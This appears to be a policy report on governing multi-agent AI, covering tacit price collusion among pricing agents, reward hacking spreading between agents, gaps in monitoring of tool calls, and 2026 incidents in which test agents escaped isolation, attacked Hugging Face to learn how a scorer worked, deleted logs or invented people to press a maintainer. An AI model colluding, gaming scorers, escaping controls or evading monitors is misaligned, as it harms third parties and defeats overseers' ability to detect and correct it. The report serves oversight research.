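Frequent repricing makes the condition easier to meet. A shop that values next year's profit at half of this year's would fall short of the 0.57 threshold if it changed prices once a year. If it changed them daily, the same yearly discount would mean valuing tomorrow's profit at about 0.998 of today's, well above the threshold. Undercutting would then bring only one day's gain before the other shop responded.

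The condition is harder to meet with more sellers, because each gets a smaller share of the high-price profit but could still earn as much by undercutting the others. The following table assumes that the sellers together earn 20 at the high price and 8 when they compete, and that one seller undercutting the rest earns 18 regardless of how many sellers there are.

| Sellers | Each earns at the high price | Each earns when competing | Lowest δ at which the high price holds |
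|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 6.67 | 2.67 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Every seller has to meet the condition, so one impatient seller can bring prices down. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) applies this point to agents built on language models. When agents differ in patience, the least patient has the strongest reason to undercut the others. The formula also does not determine whether agents will reach the high price, since competing every day is just as stable.

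Copies of one model might not need the threat of a price war to keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues discuss, in theory and without a pricing example, the idea that an agent facing a near-copy of itself expects the copy to make the same choice. Let q be the probability the agent assigns to the copy matching its choice, and suppose a shop earns nothing on a day when the other undercuts it. Charging the high price is then worth 10q, and undercutting is worth 4q + 18(1 − q). The high price earns at least as much if q is at least 0.75, even if the shops meet only once.

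### Do pricing agents collude?

The best evidence from a real market comes from petrol stations in Germany, which began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017, before there were agents built on language models. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), margins in places with two competing stations rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. If the software had simply been better at setting prices, a single adopter should have gained too. Hammond and colleagues estimate the increase at 28% for markets with two stations, while Reid and colleagues estimate roughly 36% for markets with two or three.

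High prices alone would have been weaker evidence of collusion. Hammond and colleagues describe how, in 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both offered the same biology textbook for $24 million. Neither seller is likely to have profited.

Agents built on language models have so far colluded mainly in simulated markets. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes apparently the first experiments of this kind, in which Fish and colleagues tested whether such agents would reach prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Reid and colleagues consider this behaviour demonstrated in simulation. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), Lee and Park tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers and concluded that reading an agent's stated reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard.

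Agents can also avoid competing on price by dividing up the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which simulated firms, each run by a language model with a memory of past rounds, sold several products. The firms came to specialise in different products without communicating directly.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to real markets, where companies use different models, instructions and information. These differences make high prices harder to sustain. But if most sellers rent the same few models and give them the same instruction to maximise profit, real markets will look more like the simulations.

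### Group failures that are not collusion

Groups of agents also fail in ways that can be mistaken for collusion but need different remedies. One way to identify collusion is to check whether an agent benefits from its behaviour only if the others go along with it. For example, a shop that keeps its price high loses customers unless its rival does the same, whereas an agent that copies a successful method of cheating benefits whether or not anyone else cheats.

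*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how cheating spreads between agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed, but it was told not to write code just to get past the test. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

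Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them cheated too. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three further rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

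This is the spread of a bad habit rather than collusion, because each agent could pass the test without help. The spread is not inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The reviewer's strictness is mildly reassuring about AI systems that oversee each other, but the reviewer had nothing to gain from approving a cheat.

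Agents can also do harm together because none of them takes responsibility for the result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked both single agents and teams of one manager and eight programmers to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No software could do both, because treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test group of 100, and nobody else, would already cost $1,445 on average.

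The agents therefore had to choose, and the teams tended to sacrifice patients' safety. With Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the teams' software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agents' software. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at three points. Developers therefore cannot predict a team's behavior from tests of a single agent or from a team's results on another task.

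Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software or to fix the problems they found. These differences accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage, though they explained the results on the news task less well. Neither a group chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably helped. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent authorized to change any part of the software. This was diffusion of responsibility rather than collusion, because none of the agents was pursuing a forbidden goal. Restricting what agents may tell each other is a sensible precaution against open collusion, but it could make this problem worse by preventing one agent from warning the others.

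Hammond and colleagues call it miscoordination when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. They trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, then had both make way for an emergency vehicle. The models failed in 31 of 40 simulations because one moved to the right and the other to the left. Without this training, they failed in only two. Agents can also fail by making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents left shared capacity unused, and giving the agents in a group different random numbers reduced the loss.

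Agents that serve different people can also end up in conflict, which Hammond and colleagues define to include any outcome that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone else. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, both with a separate agent for each user and with a single coordinator for everyone. In one set of scenarios, researchers' agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Separate Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 7% of the best possible result when they could not message each other and 30% when they could, while the coordinator achieved 64%.

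As groups of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, which is closer to the opposite of collusion. In another setting, agents had to find appointments for urgent patients at a fully booked clinic. Adding explicit booking rules to the instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

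These failures are somewhat reassuring, because agents that cannot share a budget may also struggle to run a cartel. But tacit price collusion is much easier for an agent than dividing up a budget. Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to decline as models improve, whereas collusion could get worse.

### What developers have to assess

The EU's Code of Practice (2025) lists collusion with other AI systems as a possible source of systemic risk, so it asks signatories to consider it when they assess their models. This places the code at the second level of coverage. However, a developer's assessment centres on its own model. The developer can test whether copies of that model collude with each other, and perhaps with a few rival models, but it cannot know how thousands of companies will instruct their agents.

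The code's reporting rules have the same limitation. A developer must report a serious incident that involves its own model. If agents built on three companies' models caused harm together, each developer would know only part of what happened, and the EU's AI Office would have to combine their reports. Inflated prices might not be reported at all, because overcharging customers does not clearly fit any of the harms the code lists. These are disruption of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity breaches, death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

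These duties also apply to only a few developers. The experts who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. A shop could run its pricing agent on a smaller model from a developer outside that group.

The frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their thresholds for one model at a time. Goemans, Altman and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026) that this approach has limits. They warn that many interacting AI systems can have a "collective capability" that developers cannot predict from any one model.

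Shanghai AI Laboratory is an exception among developers because its framework lists collusion among seven main risks, as Liu and colleagues explain. But the laboratory describes collusion as several agents using deception, such as impersonation, to obtain money or information illegally. That description fits agents committing fraud together better than two pricing agents that collude without deceiving anyone. The February 2026 update has new results for five of the seven risks, but none for collusion.

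According to Speeki's *Multi-agent systems*, a vendor's summary, the Berkeley profile also discusses collusion as one of the dangers that testing each agent separately would miss. This puts the profile at least at the first level, but naming the risk does not give anyone the power to inspect another company's agents.

### Agents with different owners

Reid and colleagues offer the most detailed measures against collusion, mainly for agents that meet in a marketplace with shared rules. In their example, several large retailers sell through one online marketplace, which forbids price fixing. Each retailer tells its pricing agent to maximise profit. The agents learn that their rivals match every price cut and often follow price rises, so prices settle well above the competitive level.

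A retailer could limit its agent to messages in a fixed format, to leave less room for open collusion. It could also monitor the agent's reasoning and all its output. In some tests, it could tell the agent that nobody is watching and see whether its behaviour changes. But a retailer that profits from high prices has little reason to do any of this, so Reid and colleagues want the marketplace to make such controls a condition of taking part. The marketplace operator would also look for synchronised price changes across all sellers and could suspend the agents involved.

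These proposals would reach the fourth level of coverage within the marketplace, because the operator can remove an agent. However, they are only options, and parallel prices may have an innocent cause, such as a rise in wholesale prices. The study of German petrol stations accounted for this by measuring margins above wholesale prices, but a marketplace may not know what its sellers pay for their goods.

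The operator may also have mixed motives, especially if it takes a percentage of each sale. *Institutional AI* describes work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform operator and its sellers independently learn strategies that exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents.

If the retailers sell through their own websites, no platform operator can observe them all. Each retailer has records of its own agent, and outsiders can see only the prices. Colluding agents could also influence the reputation scores and customs that newcomers rely on, so the collusion might continue after the original agents have gone. Reid and colleagues suggest that volunteers could pool their monitoring, but consider such methods to be at an early stage.

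Their report comes closest to covering collusion between agents with different owners. Outside a shared marketplace, no one has both a duty to combine the evidence and the power to act on it.

### Why competition law may not apply

Competition law is binding, and authorities can investigate and punish companies under it. In the United States and the European Union, however, the main ban on price fixing applies to agreements and other concerted action between companies. Companies that watch each other's prices and respond independently generally do not break it, even if their prices end up as high as a cartel's. Hammond and colleagues warn that existing law may not prohibit some forms of AI collusion.

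This limit is reasonable because matching a rival's price is often just normal competition, and a court could hardly order a shopkeeper to ignore what the shop next door charges. The argument is weaker for software, because an authority could run a pricing agent in a simulated market, see whether prices stay high and require a change if they do. Changing the market may also work. Hammond and colleagues cite research in which collusion became harder when sellers had to choose from fewer, more widely spaced prices. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies test their agents together, but nobody is required to do so before letting an agent set prices.

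Open collusion would be easier to prosecute. If two shops' agents settle on a price by exchanging messages, the messages are evidence of something very like an agreement. A court might still have to decide whether a deal that neither owner knew about counts as an agreement between the shops.

### Abilities that only a group has

A group of agents may be able to do something dangerous that none of its members can do alone. Suppose a cyberattack has two steps. One model completes the first step 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, while another model has the opposite strengths. If the steps are independent, either model alone completes the whole attack only 9% of the time. If each model does the step it is better at, they succeed 81% of the time. A framework that tests each model alone against a 50% threshold would classify both as safe.

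Srinivasan and colleagues cite a study in which people combined individually safe models to carry out harmful tasks that neither model could do reliably alone. In another study, teams of agents exploited previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents did. People set up these groups, so the results show the potential for misuse, not that agents would join forces on their own. Agents may also coordinate without an organiser. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents prompted to consider what the others might do settled into stable, distinct roles that nobody had assigned.

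Developers could test the most likely combinations of models, starting with teams of their own model, since customers already deploy those. They can reasonably object that they cannot test every combination, because twenty models make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, before counting different tools and instructions. Goemans and colleagues recommend governing the interactions between agents and the cloud services they run on, in addition to individual models.

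The report by Reid and colleagues again comes closest to addressing this risk. It discusses mapping which agents influence which others to find dangerous concentrations of ability, but Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the infrastructure to do this in open environments does not exist. The frontier safety frameworks of the three large American developers set no threshold for the combined capabilities of a group of agents, and no document makes anyone responsible for a group whose members come from several developers.

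### One owner posing as many

One person or company can also run many agents that pretend to be independent, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. In an example by Reid and colleagues, an agent registers several identities and uses them to post good reviews of each other. Another company's agent checks the reviews and sees a seller that many customers seem to trust.

False identities can also disguise a lack of competition. In the pricing example, four independent sellers can keep prices high only if each puts a weight of at least 0.81 on the next day's profit. If two owners secretly run two sellers each, the threshold falls to 0.57, although customers still see four competitors. If one owner runs all four, that owner can set the price alone. In that case, a ban on agreements between companies would not obviously apply, because there is only one company, but laws against fraud or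 fake reviews might.

Security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. Running several agents is not deceptive in itself, but other agents cannot easily tell how many independent parties they are dealing with. Reid and colleagues cite research in which adding just one persuasive, adversarial agent to a debate between agents reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

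Their proposal to tie every agent's identity to an accountable owner would help here too, because a reputation system could then discount reviews from the same owner. They also suggest looking for groups of accounts that behave alike, as online marketplaces already do to find fake reviews. Owners of legitimate agents may object to giving up their anonymity, and checks based on official documents, phone numbers or credit cards are hard to do at scale. Reid and colleagues again come closest to covering this case, but nobody has to link an agent to its owner on the open internet.

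## Tool use that nobody monitors

Most defences against escape, accumulation and collusion work only if somebody notices what an agent is doing. Most tool calls that nobody sees in time to act on are harmless, such as looking up prices overnight, but a harmful one can go unnoticed in the same way.

How soon a supervisor must catch an agent's mistake depends on the action. IMDA, which wrote Singapore's framework for agents, contrasts an agent that schedules meetings with one that emails people outside the organisation. A supervisor who reads the logs the next morning can still move a wrongly scheduled meeting but cannot take back an email, so next-morning review is adequate only for the scheduling agent.

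### Four ways to miss a tool call

A retailer whose agent answers complaints and pays refunds may have no record of the agent's tool calls. OpenClaw, agent software that many people run on their own computers, by default writes its log to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, according to IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026). An agent can also destroy records itself. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file. When an insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it applies the patch and deletes the logs.

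The retailer may instead log every tool call but never review the logs. The agencies note that agents' logs are very large and often repetitive, which makes it hard to find the few important entries.

If the agent pays refunds through another company's payment tool, the retailer's log records the request and the reply, but not what the tool did with the customer's details. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that tools may operate outside a system's "monitoring boundary", and that operators cannot always see when an agent starts sub-agents.

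The retailer may not know it has an agent. If an employee installs OpenClaw on a work laptop, the agent gets the same access as the employee's account, and the retailer's systems may record its actions as the employee's. IMDA calls the uncontrolled spread of agents inside an organisation "agent sprawl".

These problems need different remedies. Better logging does not help if nobody reads the logs, and having more people read them does not show what happens inside another company's tool. Neither measure reveals an agent that the retailer does not know about.

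Unmonitored tool use is a separate problem from forbidden tool use, because an agent can break a rule while its supervisors are watching. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He et al., 2026) includes an interview with a developer at IBM whose agent had tried to find and delete a computer's root folder, which holds all its files. The company's cybersecurity team flagged the attempt, so the monitoring worked. By contrast, a refund agent that pays every customer the permitted maximum breaks no rule, but the cost can build up unnoticed if nobody reads its log.

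### How much there is to read

Suppose a company runs 200 agents and each makes 500 tool calls a day, which comes to 100,000 calls. If a person needs 30 seconds to read and judge each one, reading them all takes

100,000 × 30 seconds ≈ 833 hours

or a day's work for about 104 people. The company would need roughly one reader for every two agents.

It could read a random sample instead. If reviewers read a share s of all calls, and an agent's misconduct is spread over k calls, the chance that they see any of it is

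1 − (1 − s)^k

If reviewers read a random 1% of tool calls and an agent's misconduct is spread over five calls, they have about a 5% chance of seeing at least one of the five. To raise that chance to 95%, they would have to read 45% of all calls, which would take 47 people.

A reviewer who sees only one of the five calls may miss the problem, because each call can look harmless on its own. IMDA describes an attack that plants two instructions in an agent's memory at different times. One tells the agent to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares financial reports, and the other tells it to export any combined dataset to an outside backup. A reviewer who saw only one of these steps might approve it. A 1% sample has about a 0.1% chance of including at least two of the five calls.

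Reviewers could read complete tasks instead of scattered calls. If all five calls belong to one task, a reviewer who reads 1% of tasks has only a 1% chance of seeing them together, but that is ten times the 0.1% chance of seeing two of them in a sample of single calls. Reading complete tasks helps less with the memory attack, because the attacker may have planted the instructions weeks before the task in which the agent carries them out.

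Reviewing only a sample of an agent's actions makes most sense when the company can undo mistakes. IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singaporean automation company, divides its internal IT requests. An agent handles about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample of these biweekly. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos considers everything in the largest group reversible, but this is doubtful for password resets, because if an impostor obtains a new password, changing it again does not undo what the impostor did in the meantime.

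### Letting software do the reading

The obvious response to these numbers is to leave reading the calls entirely to software. The January version of the framework from Singapore's IMDA suggests three kinds of automated monitoring. Software can raise an alert when an agent crosses a fixed threshold, such as too many repeated calls in a given time, software can look for statistically unusual behaviour, or one agent can monitor another. Software can check all 100,000 calls as they happen, and if it sits between the agent and its tools, it can block a call before it runs.

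This largely solves the problem of volume if there are few false alarms. Suppose ten of the day's calls are harmful, and the monitor catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 1,009 alerts, of which nine are real. If each takes five minutes to investigate, the company needs ten or eleven people. If the monitor flags only 0.1% of harmless calls, it raises about 109 alerts, which one person can investigate in nine hours.

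Even then, more than 90% of the alerts are false, and IMDA warns that people who must continuously watch agents suffer from alert fatigue. At OpenAI, people missed a correct alert.

Automated monitoring can check logs that people have no time to read, but it covers only the data it receives. It misses calls that nobody recorded, the inner workings of other companies' tools, and agents that nobody connected to it.

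Some harmful tool calls look normal even in a complete log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an attacker who takes over one of a procurement agent's minor tools and uses it to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The log looks legitimate because a trusted agent made those calls with its own credentials.

Monitors built on language models can be unpredictable too. A monitor that follows fixed rules avoids this, but it catches only problems somebody anticipated. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. This helps most when the systems differ, since two monitors built on the same model may miss the same problems.

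### What the documents ask for

Guidance covers unmonitored tool use better than the other risks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to keep human-readable logs of the tools an agent uses and the results it gets, and a single audit log of everything agents send each other. If an agent asks to delete a log, the system should hold the request until a person has reviewed it.

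The agencies' approved list covers tools and their versions, and the organisation should regularly check that both are secure. The agencies give resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records as examples of actions that need a person's approval.

Organisations should refuse access to any agent or cryptographic key that is not on the agencies' register of authorised agents. This would stop an unlisted agent that presents its own key. But an agent that an employee has installed may use the employee's account instead, so the system would let it in as a valid user.

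These measures put the guide at the third level of coverage and partly at the fourth, since the agencies also want monitoring software to trigger alerts or pause an agent. They want people and software to review the logs together, but do not say how much people should read or how soon. An organisation could follow all the advice on logging and still read its logs too late. For remote tools, the agencies recommend verifying where a tool comes from and checking its responses for malicious instructions, but neither step shows what the tool does on its operator's computers.

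Singapore's framework is more specific about what should follow an alert. In the January version, IMDA advised organisations to match the intervention to the risk. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, a serious one may require halting the agent until a person has reviewed it, and a catastrophic malfunction may require terminating the agent. The framework also gave an example of how to divide the work, with product teams monitoring agents and cybersecurity teams responding to incidents. Based on that version, the framework reaches the fourth level within a single organisation.

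IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. It keeps the chapter on continuous monitoring and treats logging and monitoring as a core component of an agent. It also suggests checking whether human approval still works by measuring how often people overrule the agent and how long they take to respond, since a supervisor who approves every request within two seconds is probably not reading the requests.

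The January version told organisations using other companies' agents and tools to look for products that log tool calls and access history. If a vendor did not offer this, the organisation should consider an alternative or give the agent less to do. This is sensible advice for a large customer, but a small organisation can rarely negotiate for better logs, although it can choose a different vendor.

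The general standards are less detailed, but NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations keep an inventory of their AI systems, which is the natural starting point for finding undeclared agents. ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control for keeping event logs, at least while an AI system is in use. Organisations can leave this control out if they justify the decision, and those that keep logs may not read them.

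OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers tool misuse and compromised components from outside suppliers. It recommends logging tool calls as a defence against those threats, but none of its ten headings is about missing oversight itself.

The EU AI Act has the only binding rules in this group. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and deployers must monitor the systems and keep any logs they control for at least six months. These rules, like most of the Act's high-risk duties, have not taken effect yet, and they will not cover an ordinary office agent.

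| Document | For whom | Level reached | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Organisations that build, sell or run agents | Third, and part of the fourth | No guide to how much of the log people should read, or how soon |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Fourth, within one organisation | Depends on vendors for logs of outside tools |
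| OWASP's Top 10 | Builders and deployers of agents | Third | Logging only as a defence against other threats |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Third for unknown agents | Little detail on tool calls |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Third for recording | Organisations can justify leaving the control out |
| EU AI Act | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Third, from December 2027 | Excludes most agents |

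An organisation that combined the guidance in these documents would handle unrecorded and unread tool calls well, but would only partly address unknown agents. It would still have to trust whoever runs its remote tools.

### How developers handle the risks

Guidance helps only if the people who build agents can follow it. Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM, all of whom had worked on the risks of agents that other people use. In interviews of about an hour, each developer ranked five risks relevant to their product. They then took one risk their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, its consequences, and the controls against each.

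Sixteen of the 35 raised the problem of actions that nobody could explain or trace. Customers were pressing some of them to solve it. One developer said clients in regulated or high-stakes fields needed a record of every step the agent took.

Responsibility was often unclear. Fifteen developers described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they considered outside their job. One worked on an agent that combined parts from several teams, and found it hard to tell who was responsible when an action failed. If this happens inside one company, it is likely to be worse when the parts come from several companies.

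Thirteen developers said agents were too new to have mature controls, and 17 worried the available controls were inconsistent. Many of those controls, such as agents that check other agents' work, also rely on language models. One developer described adding such a check as "introducing another point of failure".

Controls also cost money and make agents less useful. Twenty-two developers mentioned the engineering work, which continues after launch because the risks change. Twelve described a trade-off with the agent's performance, and one of them observed that an agent becomes less valuable the more its tools are limited. A team under time pressure therefore has a reason to keep its list of approved tools long.

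These numbers count the developers who mentioned a subject in conversation. Only seven described restricting the agent's autonomy by having people confirm or revise its actions, but the other 28 may have restricted it this way without mentioning it. All 35 worked for one company, and Lee and colleagues note that developers experienced in addressing risks may be more aware of them than most. If so, the problems they described are probably at least as common elsewhere.

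### Personal agents with no organisation behind them

Nearly all of this guidance is written for organisations with staff, policies and somebody to read the logs. An individual who runs OpenClaw has none of these. Peter Steinberger released the software in November 2025, and people use it through chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram to handle email, appointments and research. It began as a hobby project without extensive security testing. IMDA reports that by late April 2026 a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities in it, including over ten critical ones.

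OpenClaw's default settings are permissive. It may accept instructions from anyone in a shared chat channel. Users can extend it with "skills", files of instructions and code that strangers upload to a public marketplace. IMDA cites a security company that found 341 malicious skills in the marketplace on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. Some were labelled as video downloaders but stole data from Apple computers.

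Employers can forbid such software, but a ban on office devices does not affect what people run at home. In March 2026, Chinese authorities told government agencies and state-owned companies not to install OpenClaw on office devices, as The Online Citizen's *Singapore warns against unrestricted use of OpenClaw AI agents on sensitive systems* (2026) reports.

IMDA's case study on OpenClaw comes closest to guidance for home users, as it addresses individuals as well as companies. It advises them to keep the agent away from financial transactions and sensitive personal data, run it on a separate device or cloud account, move its log to a folder that survives a restart, and avoid leaving it unsupervised for long periods. This advice reaches the third level, but it is voluntary. Other recommendations, such as sending all the agent's outgoing traffic through a filter that inspects each request,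 are realistic for a company with security staff but not for most households.

In a company, someone other than the user can check what an agent did. At home there is no second person, so the user sets the goal, grants access, approves actions and is supposed to read the log. A user who installed the agent to save time has little reason to spend that time supervising it.

The company whose model the agent uses could look for signs of trouble, because it receives the user's messages and often their files and emails. But this would mean searching people's private correspondence, and it would not work when the agent runs an open-weight model at home. Safer default settings would be less intrusive. If OpenClaw kept its log in a permanent folder by default, every user would have a record without reading any guidance. IMDA asks users to change this setting themselves, and none of the documents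 requires the makers of agent software to change the default.

People are entitled to take risks with their own files, which is a fair argument for leaving individuals alone, but the argument is weaker when an agent deals with somebody else. For example, two people's agents might negotiate the price of a used bicycle without anyone reading either log. Even the detailed Australian report by Reid and colleagues does not analyse this case directly, because it assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents.

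### Tools that agents write

Agents often reach their tools through a tool server, a program that offers functions, such as searching a database or sending a message, in a standard format. People used to write these programs, but agents increasingly write them. A UK study reportedly found that the share of tool servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% to 62%. This suggests that people can now produce tools much faster than anyone can review them. Signs of AI authorship don't show that an agent worked alone, however, because a person may have used a coding assistant and checked the result.

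The usual checks are poorly suited to tools that agents write themselves. IMDA advises users to trust skills that have inspectable source code, a known publisher or a verifiable origin, and to avoid those that nobody has recently maintained. These signs are useful for software that stays in use for years, but an agent can write a tool for one task, use it for ten minutes and delete it.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* comes closest to addressing this risk, with its approved list of tools and versions. A strictly enforced list would block a new tool server until somebody had reviewed it. But many agents have permission to run code, and a script they write can do the same job as the server without appearing on the list.

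Such scripts also make a log less informative. An agent that sends 1,000 messages through an approved email tool leaves 1,000 log entries, but if it writes a script to send them, the log may contain only one entry, for running the script. A limit on tool calls would also count that as a single call. The company can still control what the script reaches by sending its traffic through a separate filter, as IMDA recommends, but the filter has to be in place before the agent writes the script.

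No guidance document requires anyone to label tools made by agents, or to have a person or an independent program check them before other agents use them. Labels would be easy to omit, so a check by whoever publishes or hosts the tool would probably be more effective. The advice to use a list of approved tools leaves the check to each deployer, so a thousand companies using the same tool may each have to review it, or assume that someone else has.

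### Harm to people who cannot see the log

On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that a user's AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the case, treating the behaviour as specification gaming, the search for loopholes that its earlier guide had warned about.

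The agent's user could in principle have read its log, and the gym had its own booking records, but the customer who lost the place had access to neither. Data protection law may entitle people to ask a company what data it holds about them, but that customer would first have had to suspect that something was wrong.

The notice comes closest to covering this case because it addresses both people who use agents and online services. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that individuals review and approve their agents' actions, particularly when these could affect other users. It advises online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly. These measures make a repeat less likely, but they don't help the customer who has already been harmed. The notice includes no recommendation that the user or the gym inform people harmed by an agent or restore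 what they lost.

In the January version of Singapore's framework, IMDA told organisations to give users a human contact in case an agent malfunctions. This provision is meant for people who use the organisation's agent, not for someone like the customer on the waiting list, who was dealing with a gym and had no reason to think an agent was involved.

One remedy would be to show bystanders only the tool calls that affected them, since a personal agent's full log may contain its user's private messages. A simpler one would be for the gym to notify customers automatically whenever anyone removes them from a list. Customers could then object while there was still time to restore their place, and the gym would not have to work out whether a person or an agent had made the change.

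## Agents that cause harm during testing and internal use

AI agents can harm people outside the company developing them even before the company releases them. Most AI rules start to apply when a company releases a model or puts it into service, but the strongest models run inside companies first, where staff test them and use them for their own work. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for about six months before releasing it in 2023.

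Models under test often have fewer safeguards than the versions customers get. A commercial model normally refuses to break into computers, and separate filters block attempts. Testers switch these protections off when they want to know how well the model can hack, because otherwise they would mostly be measuring the protections. The most capable agents can therefore run with the fewest restrictions during testing, which is also the stage that the fewest rules cover. In the summer of 2026, agents under test broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

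### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, and intended them to work without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale by late August, played a smaller part.

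According to OpenAI's technical report, the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents attacked OpenAI's own systems later in July and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

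OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two organisations identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI had first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass off their answers as properly solved. The effort was wasted, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were concerned about.

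OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests three days later. The people leading the response to the outage did not realise how much the agents had been communicating.

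Hugging Face detected the breach on its own and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably involved. It told Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident, with the incident in mind. An alert is also not enough if the people who receive it let the test continue, as happened in June.

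### Other incidents in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem later in July, although its agents did not have to escape, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, with the developers' filters deliberately switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI ended every run within an hour of the first alert on 28 July and has found no resulting harm.

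Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Agents overstepped in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). These rates are poor estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online. AISI had also set up some tasks incorrectly, which led agents to conclude that they could not succeed within the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

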